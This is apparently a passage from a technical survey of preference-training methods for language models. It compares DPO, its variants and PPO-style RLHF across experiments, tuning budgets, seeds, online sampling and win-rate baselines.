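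Several other studies varied who wrote the responses. *3D-Properties* (2024) trained models on competition mathematics with DPO. Pairs in which the model had written both responses gave scores 3.2 to 4.3 points higher than pairs with a reference answer from the dataset as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. *InCo-DPO* (2025) also found that pairing a stronger model's response with the trained model's own did worse than using two of the trained model's responses. It suggests that always rejecting the trained model's response adds noise when that response is actually better, but the experiment had already filtered out pairs where the trained model's response scored higher. The results fit better with the programming experiments of Cai and colleagues, where a student's own failures were harmful as rejected responses. None of these experiments compared losses, so they show that authorship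 affects DPO but not whether it changes DPO's rank.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a small example of a ranking that changed with the source of the rejected responses. The task is to write a book review in a particular user's style, scored by word overlap with the user's real review. When other users' reviews served as the rejected responses, DPO scored 0.360 and another method, CoPE, scored 0.333. When a language model wrote the rejected responses instead, DPO fell to 0.332 and CoPE rose to 0.341.

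Pang and colleagues likewise changed the preference data while keeping the supervised Llama checkpoint and the GPT-4.1 judge. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored 9.4 and SimPO 6.8. On a set of 7,000 pairs from several sources, SimPO scored 7.1 and DPO 2.9, which was below the starting checkpoint's 3.7. The second dataset is far smaller, and another team tuned the DPO and SimPO models in the first comparison, so several differences besides the content of the pairs could have caused the reversal. DPO stayed ahead on the raw win rate in both cases.

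Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the effect of the checkpoint by varying only the amount of UltraChat data used in the supervised stage. The leading group of methods generally stayed the same once that stage used more than 5% of the data. However, all those checkpoints came from a single recipe, so they provide little evidence about switching to a developer's instruct model. No study in this group compares several losses across combinations of checkpoint, response author and labeller.

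### Eight methods under one protocol

In their main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues instead keep the setup fixed and tune eight losses separately within it. Their pipeline for Llama 3.1 8B closely resembles the SimPO paper's Llama Base setup. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points.

| Method | Type of loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | – | 2.6 |
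| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 |
| ORPO, preference term only | Pairwise | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 |
| ASFT, preference term only | Pointwise | 13.5 |

In the SimPO paper's version of this setup, SimPO scored 23.4 on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 15.9. Here SimPO's lead is 2.5 points, down from 7.5, and the confidence intervals overlap. ORPO trailed DPO by 5.1 points in the SimPO paper but is slightly ahead here, with its imitation term removed and a $\beta$ added. The two Llama versions differ slightly, so tuning may not explain the whole change, but most of SimPO's advantage disappeared in a very similar experiment.

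The ranking also varied with the model and the task. On a summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, differences too small to distinguish with 500 test examples. APO-Zero had the highest score. When the same model was trained on UltraFeedback, the methods showed no clear order. On Mistral 7B, IPO led on the length-controlled measure and SimPO on Arena-Hard.

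The pattern that Gorbatovski and colleagues emphasize is the division between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pointwise loss pushes each score up or down separately. With scores $r_w$ and $r_l$, simple versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma(r_w-r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

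Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. The order is already right, and the pairwise loss pushes the two apart with a weight of only 0.12. The pointwise loss pushes the chosen response up with a weight of only 0.05, but pushes the rejected one down with a weight of 0.73 because its score is above zero. If both scores were 2 lower, the pairwise weight would stay the same, but the pointwise weights would both be 0.27. A pointwise loss therefore also shifts the general level of scores for a prompt, which does not affect the order of the responses.

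The proposed explanation is that this effort uses up some of the network's capacity. Easy tasks leave capacity to spare, and neither kind of loss does well on very hard ones, so the two differ only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. This explanation fits all the results, but it would be hard to refute, because the main evidence that a task is of intermediate difficulty is that the two kinds of loss differ on it. The paper also reports toy experiments that support the explanation.

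The evidence that pairwise methods outperform pointwise ones is stronger than the evidence for why they do. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on all three measures. On Llama 8B, of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, the pairwise-pointwise split gives the largest gap, which would happen by chance one time in 70 ($p = 0.014$). Tests on the 3-billion-parameter model gave mixed results. In mathematics experiments with 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, pairwise losses performed as well as or better than pointwise ones.

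Eight methods are a small sample, and the division between the groups is not entirely clear. Cal-DPO counts as pointwise, but its loss combines a pairwise term with two penalties that hold each score near a target. If it were counted as pairwise, the groups' results would overlap, because APO-Zero beats it. The experiments also cover only fixed datasets, and the argument about capacity may not apply when the model keeps generating new pairs.

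### Tuning as part of the comparison

Gorbatovski and colleagues searched over $\beta$ when comparing the methods. The original ASFT has no such parameter, which is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to 1. Tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's summarization win rate by 43.4 points, to a few points below the other methods. With the original formula, ASFT would have looked far worse than the others at summarization.

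Meng and colleagues also tuned every method and warn that earlier papers may have reported weak baselines because they did not. But the ranges they list contain only 12 combinations of settings for DPO (three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates), compared with 48 for SimPO (two values of $\beta$, six of $\gamma$ and four learning rates). A larger search raises the best score by luck alone. If all settings were equally good and the scores differed only through independent errors of 1.2 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.7 points on average. SimPO's lead on the length-controlled measure was at least 3.8 points in every setup, so this luck explains only a small part of it.

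Settings that work in one setup can fail in another. Across the SimPO paper's four combinations of model and setup, the selected $\gamma$ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 and the learning rate from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which studies only DPO, finds that good settings do not reliably transfer between model sizes or preference datasets. It estimates that the best DPO configuration would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst, while DPO's improvement over its supervised checkpoint corresponds to winning 73.3%. The difference between good and poor settings can therefore be larger than the gain from preference training.

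Holding every setting at one value therefore favors the losses that the value happens to suit. A fairer comparison gives each loss the same number of trial runs, spread over a range that includes its designers' recommendations, and chooses the winner on questions that are not in the final test. These runs need not take a prohibitive amount of compute, since *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports that the first 20% to 30% of a run often helps predict how its settings will rank.

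### Twenty losses with five seeds

Li tested DPO and 19 variants, the most losses in any of these comparisons, and took the opposite approach to tuning by using one setting per loss. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K over its five runs. Eleven variants averaged higher, with ORPO the highest at 53.9%, and eight averaged lower, with SimPO the lowest at 38.2%.

None of the 11 higher scores passed the test for significance. Testing 19 variants at the usual 5% level would produce a false positive more often than not, so Li required a $p$-value below $0.05/19 = 0.0026$. ORPO's $p$-value was 0.013. The correction is appropriate, but five runs per loss give the test little power. If a variant's scores vary between seeds as much as DPO's do, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, it needs a lead of about six points to pass. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard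 deviations, but the standard calculation gives about 20%, even before the correction. The result rules out very large improvements over DPO at these settings, but not the improvements of two or three points that many papers report.

It is also unclear what the five seeds measured. Li found that a fault in the training code gave every run the same data order regardless of its seed, and that for 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with the same training loss. Identical models should give identical answers, yet the table lists a spread in accuracy for every loss function. After fixing the fault, Li retrained DPO with three seeds and got 49.1%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. If that smaller spread is right, ORPO's lead of more than four points would pass the corrected test. The conclusion that no variant beats DPO is therefore less secure than the number of runs suggests.

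The tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues also found no clear winner over DPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* reports that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing reviews in preliminary tests. Meng and colleagues say the same of most variants other than their own.

SimPO's last place has a more specific explanation, which is that its $\beta$ was far below the recommended range, although Li says that each variant ran with its published default settings. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ matters most. It is the amount by which the loss requires the chosen response's average log-probability per token to exceed the rejected response's. In the SimPO paper's four main setups, the ratio is between 0.12 and 0.8, so the chosen response's typical token must be 1.1 to 2.2 times as probable as the rejected one's. In Li's experiment,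 the ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5, so the token must be 148 times as probable.

Almost no pair of fluent answers can meet that demand. SimPO's weight on a pair is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the current lead per token. With Li's settings, the weight is 0.62 when $d$ is 0 and 0.60 when $d$ is 1, so training keeps pushing on solved pairs almost as hard as on unsolved ones. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 over the same range.

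### A ranking that reverses between 3B and 7B

Li also compared a smaller group of methods at several model sizes. At 3 billion parameters, supervised training came first, followed by KTO, DPO and SimPO. At 7 billion, the order was reversed. Li attributes the reversal to scale and concludes that rankings from small models do not predict those for larger ones.

The scoring method matters a lot here. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring takes a number from anywhere in the response. For 3B, the table uses the original runs, which have both scores.

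| | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised training | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible scoring, SimPO ranks fourth of five at 7B instead of first, so it no longer goes from worst to best. Supervised training still drops from first to last, but at 7B it trails SimPO by less than a point. Flexible scoring also changes the 3B results considerably, because the untrained model already solved 62.9% of the problems and every method made it worse. Strict scores at that size largely measure which method taught the answer format.

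Li attributes SimPO's higher strict score at 7B to exceptionally good formatting. The model may instead answer correctly and then keep writing. Flexible scoring usually takes the last number in the response, so a response with a stray number after the correct answer would fail the flexible test but pass the strict one.

The 7B scores also come from effectively one run per method, because the repeated runs show no variation. Li fixed the seed fault and reran the experiments at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B. At 3B, two DPO runs after the fix scored 16.5 and 12.4, a difference twice as large as SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B.

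The training method also changed with model size. The main 3B models used full training, while the 7B models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. To check whether this mattered, Li describes a factorial experiment with two model sizes and two kinds of training, but full training at 7B is missing because it needed more hardware than was available. LoRA made little difference at 3B, so it is a less likely cause of the reversal. It could still matter at 7B, but testing that would have required the missing runs.

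### Different data for different methods

Supervised training also learned from the gold answers in GSM8K's training set, while the preference methods learned from pairs the model generated itself. Its 5.3-point lead over DPO at 1.5B may therefore come from the loss or from the better answers. Gold answers also end with the result in the exact format that strict scoring requires, which would help most at 3B, where format was the main obstacle.

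The data alone could produce a reversal between model sizes, even if the losses played no part. A small model makes many mistakes, so good solutions from outside can teach it a lot, while pairs of its own answers may contain little worth preferring. A 7B model that already solves three quarters of the problems can generate many correct solutions, often more detailed than the gold ones, and has less to gain from imitation. One could test this by giving both kinds of training the same text, with gold answers as both the supervised targets and the chosen responses, and then repeating the comparison with the model's own correct answers.

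All the runs started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct checkpoints. Li defends the choice as common practice and notes that DPO and SimPO still gained 8 and 10 points at 7B. The choice is reasonable for a company that fine-tunes released chat models. But an instruct checkpoint can already answer questions, so these runs can't show the main benefit of supervised training, and ORPO's imitation term contributes less than it does in the one-stage recipe.

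The study's summary puts the effect of the loss at about 1 point and the effect of model scale at about 50. The 50 points mostly reflect the starting checkpoints, which already differ by 56 points between 0.5B and 7B before training. The 1-point estimate is hard to reconcile with the study's own results, in which the preference methods at 7B differ by 5.6 points with strict scoring and 4.0 with flexible scoring. On the harder MATH benchmark, five methods at 1.5B finished within 0.54 points of one another. Li describes SimPO as rising from last to second there, but each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the MATH scores are too close to rank the methods.

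## Comparing DPO with reward-model RLHF

Most of the comparisons so far gave every loss the same stored pairs, but DPO and RLHF are harder to compare because they use a preference dataset differently. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs. RLHF uses the pairs only to fit the reward model, and trains the language model on its own responses, generated during training. Two runs can therefore start from the same checkpoint and use the same labels, yet train the language model on entirely different text.

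### How PPO uses the labels

RLHF usually uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each prompt, the current model writes a response. The reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Another network, the value model, predicts the score the current model would typically get. PPO makes the response's tokens more probable if the score is above the prediction and less probable if it is below. It also limits the size of each update. The updated model then answers the next prompts.

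Suppose that in the stored pair for the egg prompt, the chosen answer is direct and the rejected one is evasive. Midway through training, the model also writes padded answers, which give the right time after three paragraphs on egg sizes and altitude. The table shows how each method changes a simple model with a separate adjustable entry for each response. Leaving out the KL penalty, PPO's push on a response is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score.

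| Response | Share of answers | DPO on the stored pair | PPO with an accurate reward model | PPO with a reward model that overrates length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50% | Pushed up | Score 1.0, push +0.26 | Score 1.0, push 0 |
| Evasive | 10% | Pushed down | Score −1.0, push −0.15 | Score −1.0, push −0.20 |
| Padded | 40% | No push | Score 0.2, push −0.11 | Score 1.5, push +0.20 |

When the reward model is accurate, PPO corrects a fault that appears only in newly generated responses, but a flawed reward model causes PPO to train the language model to pad its answers.

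The fresh responses add no new human judgments, because the reward model learned to score them from the stored pairs alone. For this reason, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, classify PPO-style training as offline reinforcement learning. They find it surprising that fresh sampling helps even though both kinds of method learn from the same data.

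PPO also applies its KL penalty to responses sampled from the current model, whereas DPO measures the shift from the reference model only on stored responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) proves that any exact solution to PPO's objective also minimizes the DPO loss, but a minimizer of the DPO loss need not solve PPO's objective. In the paper's example, the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and gives none to a third. If the only pair compares the first two, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected response has zero probability, even if the third response has 90%, but PPO's optimum gives the third response zero probability.

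Real reference models don't assign probabilities of exactly zero, and real DPO runs stop well short of such extremes. But the problem also appeared in a small simulation with eight possible responses per prompt, where DPO raised the probability of a response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

### One dataset, several budgets

Researchers could equalize at least five things between DPO and reward-model RLHF: labels, prompts, generated samples, reward-model queries and computation. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) equalized the labels and prompts by training the supervised checkpoint of Tülu 2 13B with each method on the same UltraFeedback pairs.

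| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 60,908 | 60,908 |
| Prompts | 60,908 | 60,908 |
| Passes through the prompts | 3 | 1 |
| Stored responses used to train the language model | 121,816 | 0 |
| Fresh responses | 0 | 60,908 |
| Reward-model queries | 0 | 60,908 |
| Training time | 9 hours | About 60 hours, plus 10 for the reward model |

Over three passes, DPO trains on stored responses 365,448 times, six times PPO's number of fresh responses. PPO still takes nearly eight times as long, because generating responses uses more than 95% of its training time. (The hours are only a rough guide to computation, since the runs used hardware clusters of two sizes.)

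Computation, samples and prompt coverage can't all be equalized at once. Equalizing computation would give DPO another 61 hours, enough for almost seven more runs or most of a search over three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates. Equalizing samples would mean generating 60,908 fresh responses for DPO too and labelling them with the reward model. Because DPO needs two responses per prompt, these would cover only half the prompts. Covering all the prompts would take twice as many samples and reward-model queries as PPO used.

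Keeping responses fresh also slows PPO training. When Ivison and colleagues generated responses for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, the model trained on slightly outdated responses. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score over the paper's benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 61.1. That drop is hard to distinguish from noise, because the paper also reports an average of 62.2 for the 64-prompt setup.

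### The PPO baselines in the DPO paper

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they compared it with PPO on three tasks, with a different kind of PPO baseline for each.

For film reviews, DPO and PPO started from the same supervised GPT-2 checkpoint. DPO earned more reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward, which came from the sentiment classifier. The classifier gave PPO better information about the reward than any set of preference pairs could, so PPO's lower score suggests that it optimized the reward poorly.

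The summarization experiment is the closest to a controlled comparison. DPO and PPO both fine-tuned the same public GPT-J checkpoint. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. PPO had extra unlabelled prompts to train on, and Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned DPO's $\beta$. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

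The DPO paper's dialogue experiment doesn't include a PPO model trained from the same starting checkpoint as DPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly released PPO model, described as a 6-billion-parameter Pythia, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. They instead used the best of 128 answers from Preferred-FT as a "rough proxy" for PPO. Matching this proxy doesn't show that DPO beats a working PPO model. Xu and colleagues later trained Llama 2 7B on the same dialogue dataset with both methods. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

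### Equal labels, unequal samples

Four papers from April to June 2024 examined the gap more closely. Their models are now old, but their designs still show what could cause it.

Ivison and colleagues repeated their comparison on five datasets. The scores are averages over six categories of benchmark, and the supervised checkpoint scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
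| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets used to compare them, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered much more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. Without the safety category, DPO would have led on that dataset. PPO led in coding on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average. DPO was better at truthfulness by 2.5 points on average, although PPO won that category on UltraFeedback.

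RLHF can also get more from the same labels by fitting them with a larger reward model. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8 and its GSM8K score from 53.0 to 58.0. With unlabelled GSM8K training questions as the prompts, the GSM8K score reached 62, up from 46 before preference training. Adding mathematics and coding prompts did not improve the overall average, however. On Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model. (The paper's text says at one point that DPO did better on Llama 3, but its scores show the opposite.)

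Xu and colleagues found that PPO's results depend heavily on how well researchers run it. In their experiment on the APPS programming benchmark, a problem counted as solved if any of five programs passed its tests. The supervised CodeLlama 34B checkpoint solved 38.6% of the introductory problems, but basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages (how far each score exceeds the value model's prediction) brought it to 38.1%, and larger batches then raised it to 42.3%. Also updating the reference model slowly during training raised it to 44.4%, whereas ordinary DPO keeps its reference model fixed.

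They also tested DPO-Iter, which runs DPO in rounds. In each round, the latest model writes new responses and a reward model labels them. For programming, test cases replaced the reward model for both methods. For dialogue, the table gives the score from a separate reward model; for the SafeRLHF dataset, the percentage of safe answers and a helpfulness score; and for programming, the percentage of problems solved.

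| Test | DPO, stored pairs | DPO-Iter | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue reward | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers | 71.8 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Helpfulness | −1.62 | −2.96 | +4.47 |
| APPS, introductory problems | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContest | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Fresh pairs closed 63% of the gap in dialogue and all of it in safety, but DPO-Iter's answers were even less helpful than those of ordinary DPO. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised ordinary DPO's helpfulness score from −1.62 to +2.46, though only 80.8% of its answers were then safe.

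On the CodeContest programming problems, DPO-Iter did worse than the supervised checkpoint, which solved 15.2%. DPO solved none, but this is hard to interpret as a fair measure of the method because the model had collapsed into writing meaningless code. Liu, Liu and Cohan saw similar failures when $\beta$ was too low. Tuning made a large difference on APPS, where DPO-Iter's 34.2% was 16 points above the basic PPO run, but rescaling the advantages was enough to put PPO ahead.

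### Separating fresh responses from the loss

PPO and DPO differ in both their losses and their training responses, so a performance gap between them can't show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both offline and online training. Offline runs used stored pairs of responses. In online runs, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a preference model trained on the same stored pairs picked the better one. An 11-billion-parameter model, used in place of people, labelled the stored pairs and judged the results.

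Online training did better on all four datasets at the same KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, and it also reached higher best scores. Tuning can't explain its advantage, because Tang and colleagues searched over settings for the offline runs but used fixed settings for the online ones. However, they did not equalize computation between the two, and most of the trained models had only 770 million parameters.

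They then tested whether the online responses were simply better or more varied. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new copy of the starting checkpoint on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the new model reaches each pair with the same parameters as the model that generated it. Shuffling the pairs keeps the responses and labels the same, but most pairs then come from a different stage of training. Performance with the shuffled pairs was little better than with the original offline pairs, except on the Chatbot Arena data. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance, so the responses need to be recent but not fully up to date.

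The timing matters less with a loss that only imitates the winning response, where shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. The disadvantage of shuffled pairs also shrank on two of three tasks as the trained models grew to 11 billion parameters.

Offline training improved only slightly on the starting checkpoint when both responses in every pair came from the final online model, even though those responses were high quality. Pairs with at least one response from the starting checkpoint worked better. This fits the earlier finding by Geng and colleagues that training a student on pairs from two much stronger models made it worse.

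A separate reward model may also judge responses more accurately than the implicit reward of a model trained offline. On pairs generated during online training, the preference model agreed with the 11-billion-parameter judge more often than the offline model did. The preference model became less accurate as the trained model's responses grew less like the original data, which helps explain why online training eventually made the responses worse too.

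Tajwar and colleagues conclude that fresh sampling matters most when the best responses are improbable under the reference model, and that offline training can be enough when they are already common. If the starting checkpoint produces an excellent answer one time in three, five stored samples will include at least one for 87% of prompts. If it does so one time in 1,000, they will include one for only 0.5% of prompts. Online training can reach rare answers in stages, by making moderately good answers more common first and then sampling from the improved model. Losses that lower the probability of bad responses, as DPO's does, also help when good answers are rare, and Tajwar and colleagues find that this benefit complements that of online sampling.

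### Results from 2025 and 2026

Li reports a much larger advantage for online training. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.0% with an online method called SGRPO, 54.4% after supervised training, and 49.1% after DPO. SGRPO is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces PPO's value model with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. The model writes the answers, four per prompt in this experiment, and training favors those that score above the group's average.

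This 8.9-point lead over DPO can't be attributed to fresh responses alone. SGRPO appears to take its reward from checking whether answers are correct, rather than from a reward model fitted to the preference pairs. It also ran with no KL penalty, so no reference model constrained it. Training took about six times as long as supervised training and used two GPUs instead of one.

Online sampling also did not help consistently. Two other versions of GRPO scored only 39.6% and 5.2%, both after a single pass through the data. On the harder MATH benchmark, SGRPO scored 26.6% and DPO scored 26.5%. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO scored 32.5% on GSM8K, slightly below DPO's 34.0%.

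Li suggests that the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from. A correctness reward can't distinguish between samples that are all wrong. If every problem were equally hard, all four samples would be wrong on 42% of problems at the smaller model's starting accuracy and on 22% at the larger model's.

Preference training can also change which positions a model takes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same supervised checkpoints with PPO, DPO and SimPO on the same preference data. They then asked the models about contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. They report little change on UltraFeedback, where the chosen and rejected responses usually take similar positions. They also built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response that supported a position and one that opposed it.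 The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer.

| Training pairs and topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| UltraFeedback, climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Opposed pairs with support chosen, immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |

When the pairs clearly favored one side on immigration, PPO left the model's position unchanged, while DPO changed it a lot. On UltraFeedback, PPO moved the model further toward support than DPO did, and a shift of 0.20 does not seem minimal. The same labels can evidently produce different changes under the two methods, but neither method always changes the model more.

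Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability on the opposed pairs to its KL penalty, and PPO did change more with a weaker penalty. But DPO is derived from an objective with the same penalty, so the strength of the penalty in each run matters more than its presence. They also describe a smaller $\beta$ as keeping DPO closer to its reference model, but DPO's derivation implies the opposite. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did, would show how much of the difference arises because one run was allowed to move further from its reference model.

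### Should DPO get fresh pairs too?

One view is that online sampling is part of RLHF and should count in its favor. A developer with a fixed set of labels can train a reward model on them, generate as many new responses as compute allows, and score them without collecting more human judgments. Without those new responses, there would be much less reason to build a reward model. On this view, Ivison and colleagues made the right comparison by giving both methods the same labels and letting each use them in its own way. Developers would then have to decide whether PPO's 0.7-point advantage justifies its much longer training time.

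The opposing view is that fresh responses are a property of the data, and DPO can train on them too. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline algorithm with a repeatedly updated dataset is effectively an online one. If PPO trains on fresh responses and DPO on old ones, the result can't show which loss is better. Researchers should therefore train DPO on new pairs, labelled by the same reward model, before comparing the losses.

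With fresh pairs, DPO and reward-model RLHF can make very similar updates. Suppose GRPO samples two responses to a prompt. It subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so the better response gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however far apart their scores are. Leaving aside the KL penalty and any adjustment for length, the update points in the same direction as DPO's gradient for that pair, but without DPO's shrinking weight.

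Li cites a 2025 paper in which Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO and DPO are theoretically equivalent, and says that SGRPO's lead partly contradicts this. But that lead comes from comparing GRPO on fresh responses with DPO on stored ones, so it doesn't show whether the methods are equivalent on the same data.

"Online DPO" can refer to several procedures. DPO-Iter refreshes both the chosen and rejected responses once per round, while Tang and colleagues' online runs refresh both at every step. The version that Pan, Cai and colleagues studied in 2025 refreshes only the rejected response. Li's list of 20 losses includes one labelled "Online DPO", which scored 48.4% against 49.8% for ordinary DPO, but that experiment varied the loss, not the source of the responses. Training on fresh pairs also risks the cycling that Chen and colleagues identified.

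Training DPO on newly generated preference pairs makes the loss comparison fairer, but it requires generating responses throughout training and scoring them with a reward model or another judge. DPO still doesn't need PPO's value model, but it loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

A study can address both views by reporting results for DPO on stored pairs, DPO on fresh pairs, and PPO. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, PPO led ordinary DPO by 0.107 on the reward scale. Fresh, relabelled pairs account for 0.067 of that lead. The other 0.040 combines the effects of the loss, the tuning and PPO's more frequent sampling. A complete experiment would also run PPO on stored pairs, but Tang and colleagues note that there is no clear way to do this, because PPO is designed for responses that the model wrote itself.

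## Which responses the finished models are judged against

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to a baseline response. Let $p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y_0$ as an answer to prompt $x$. The win rate of a model $\pi$ against a baseline $b$ is

$$W_b(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim b}\big[p(y \succ y_0\mid x)\big]$$

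Ties usually count as half a win, so every model scores 50% against itself. By definition, a win rate always describes a model relative to $b$.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that without further assumptions, preference data support only an average of win probabilities like the one above, although one may first apply an increasing function to each probability. They start from two requirements. For a single prompt, response and baseline response, a higher chance of winning must mean a higher score. With many of each, the score must weight them by how often they occur. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, average reward also qualifies, and the baseline then cancels when one compares two models. But that calculation needs the true rewards, which nobody has for open-ended questions.

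### The usual baselines

| Baseline response | Example | Meaning of a 50% win rate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answer, or the chosen response in a test set | The dataset's own summaries | Parity with the dataset's writers | Trained models may nearly always win |
| Starting checkpoint's response | A DPO model against its supervised checkpoint | Preference training brought no net gain | The baseline changes with the checkpoint |
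| Another trained model's response | PPO against DPO | The two trained models tie | The number of pairings grows quickly |
| Fixed strong model's response | GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-0314 in Arena-Hard | Parity with that model | Small models nearly always lose, and the baseline ages |

Win rates against the starting checkpoint are easy to misread when compared across papers. If Lab A started from a much stronger checkpoint than Lab B, but each reported that its model beat its starting checkpoint 70% of the time, the two models would look equally good.

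A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it can be too strong for some models and too weak for others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists scores from 0 to 1 for 72 models against GPT-4-0314. OpenAI's o1-mini leads with 0.79, and Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct scores 0.67. Against the same baseline, the Mistral model that Meng and colleagues trained with DPO from a supervised checkpoint won only 10.4% of comparisons. The top models on that list date from 2024, so GPT-4-0314 is now a weak baseline for any leading model.

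### Two models that swap places

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Model A is steady, and every answer it gives has a reward of 1. Model B is erratic, with a reward of 3 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. Both average 1. Their win rates against three baselines, each with a constant reward, are:

| Baseline's reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak) | 73.1% | 61.1% |
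| 1 (middling) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 (strong) | 11.9% | 25.9% |

Model A leads model B by 12 points when both are judged against the weak baseline, trails by 14 against the strong one, and ties when the two are compared directly. An answer's win rate can't exceed 100%, so B gains little from being far better than the weak baseline on half the prompts, and it falls behind A because its other answers are poor. Against the strong baseline, A's adequate answers nearly always lose, while B's best answers win half the time.

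Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, a single ideal model has the highest win rate against every baseline. Their result is consistent with the swap because it concerns a model that always gives the best response, which neither A nor B does.

An inconsistent judge can cause further swaps. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a judge prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C. They tested four sets of three models on AlpacaEval's questions. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, these cases appeared on 4% to 8% of questions, most often when the three models were of similar quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they appeared on more than 20%, largely because its verdicts depended on which answer came first.

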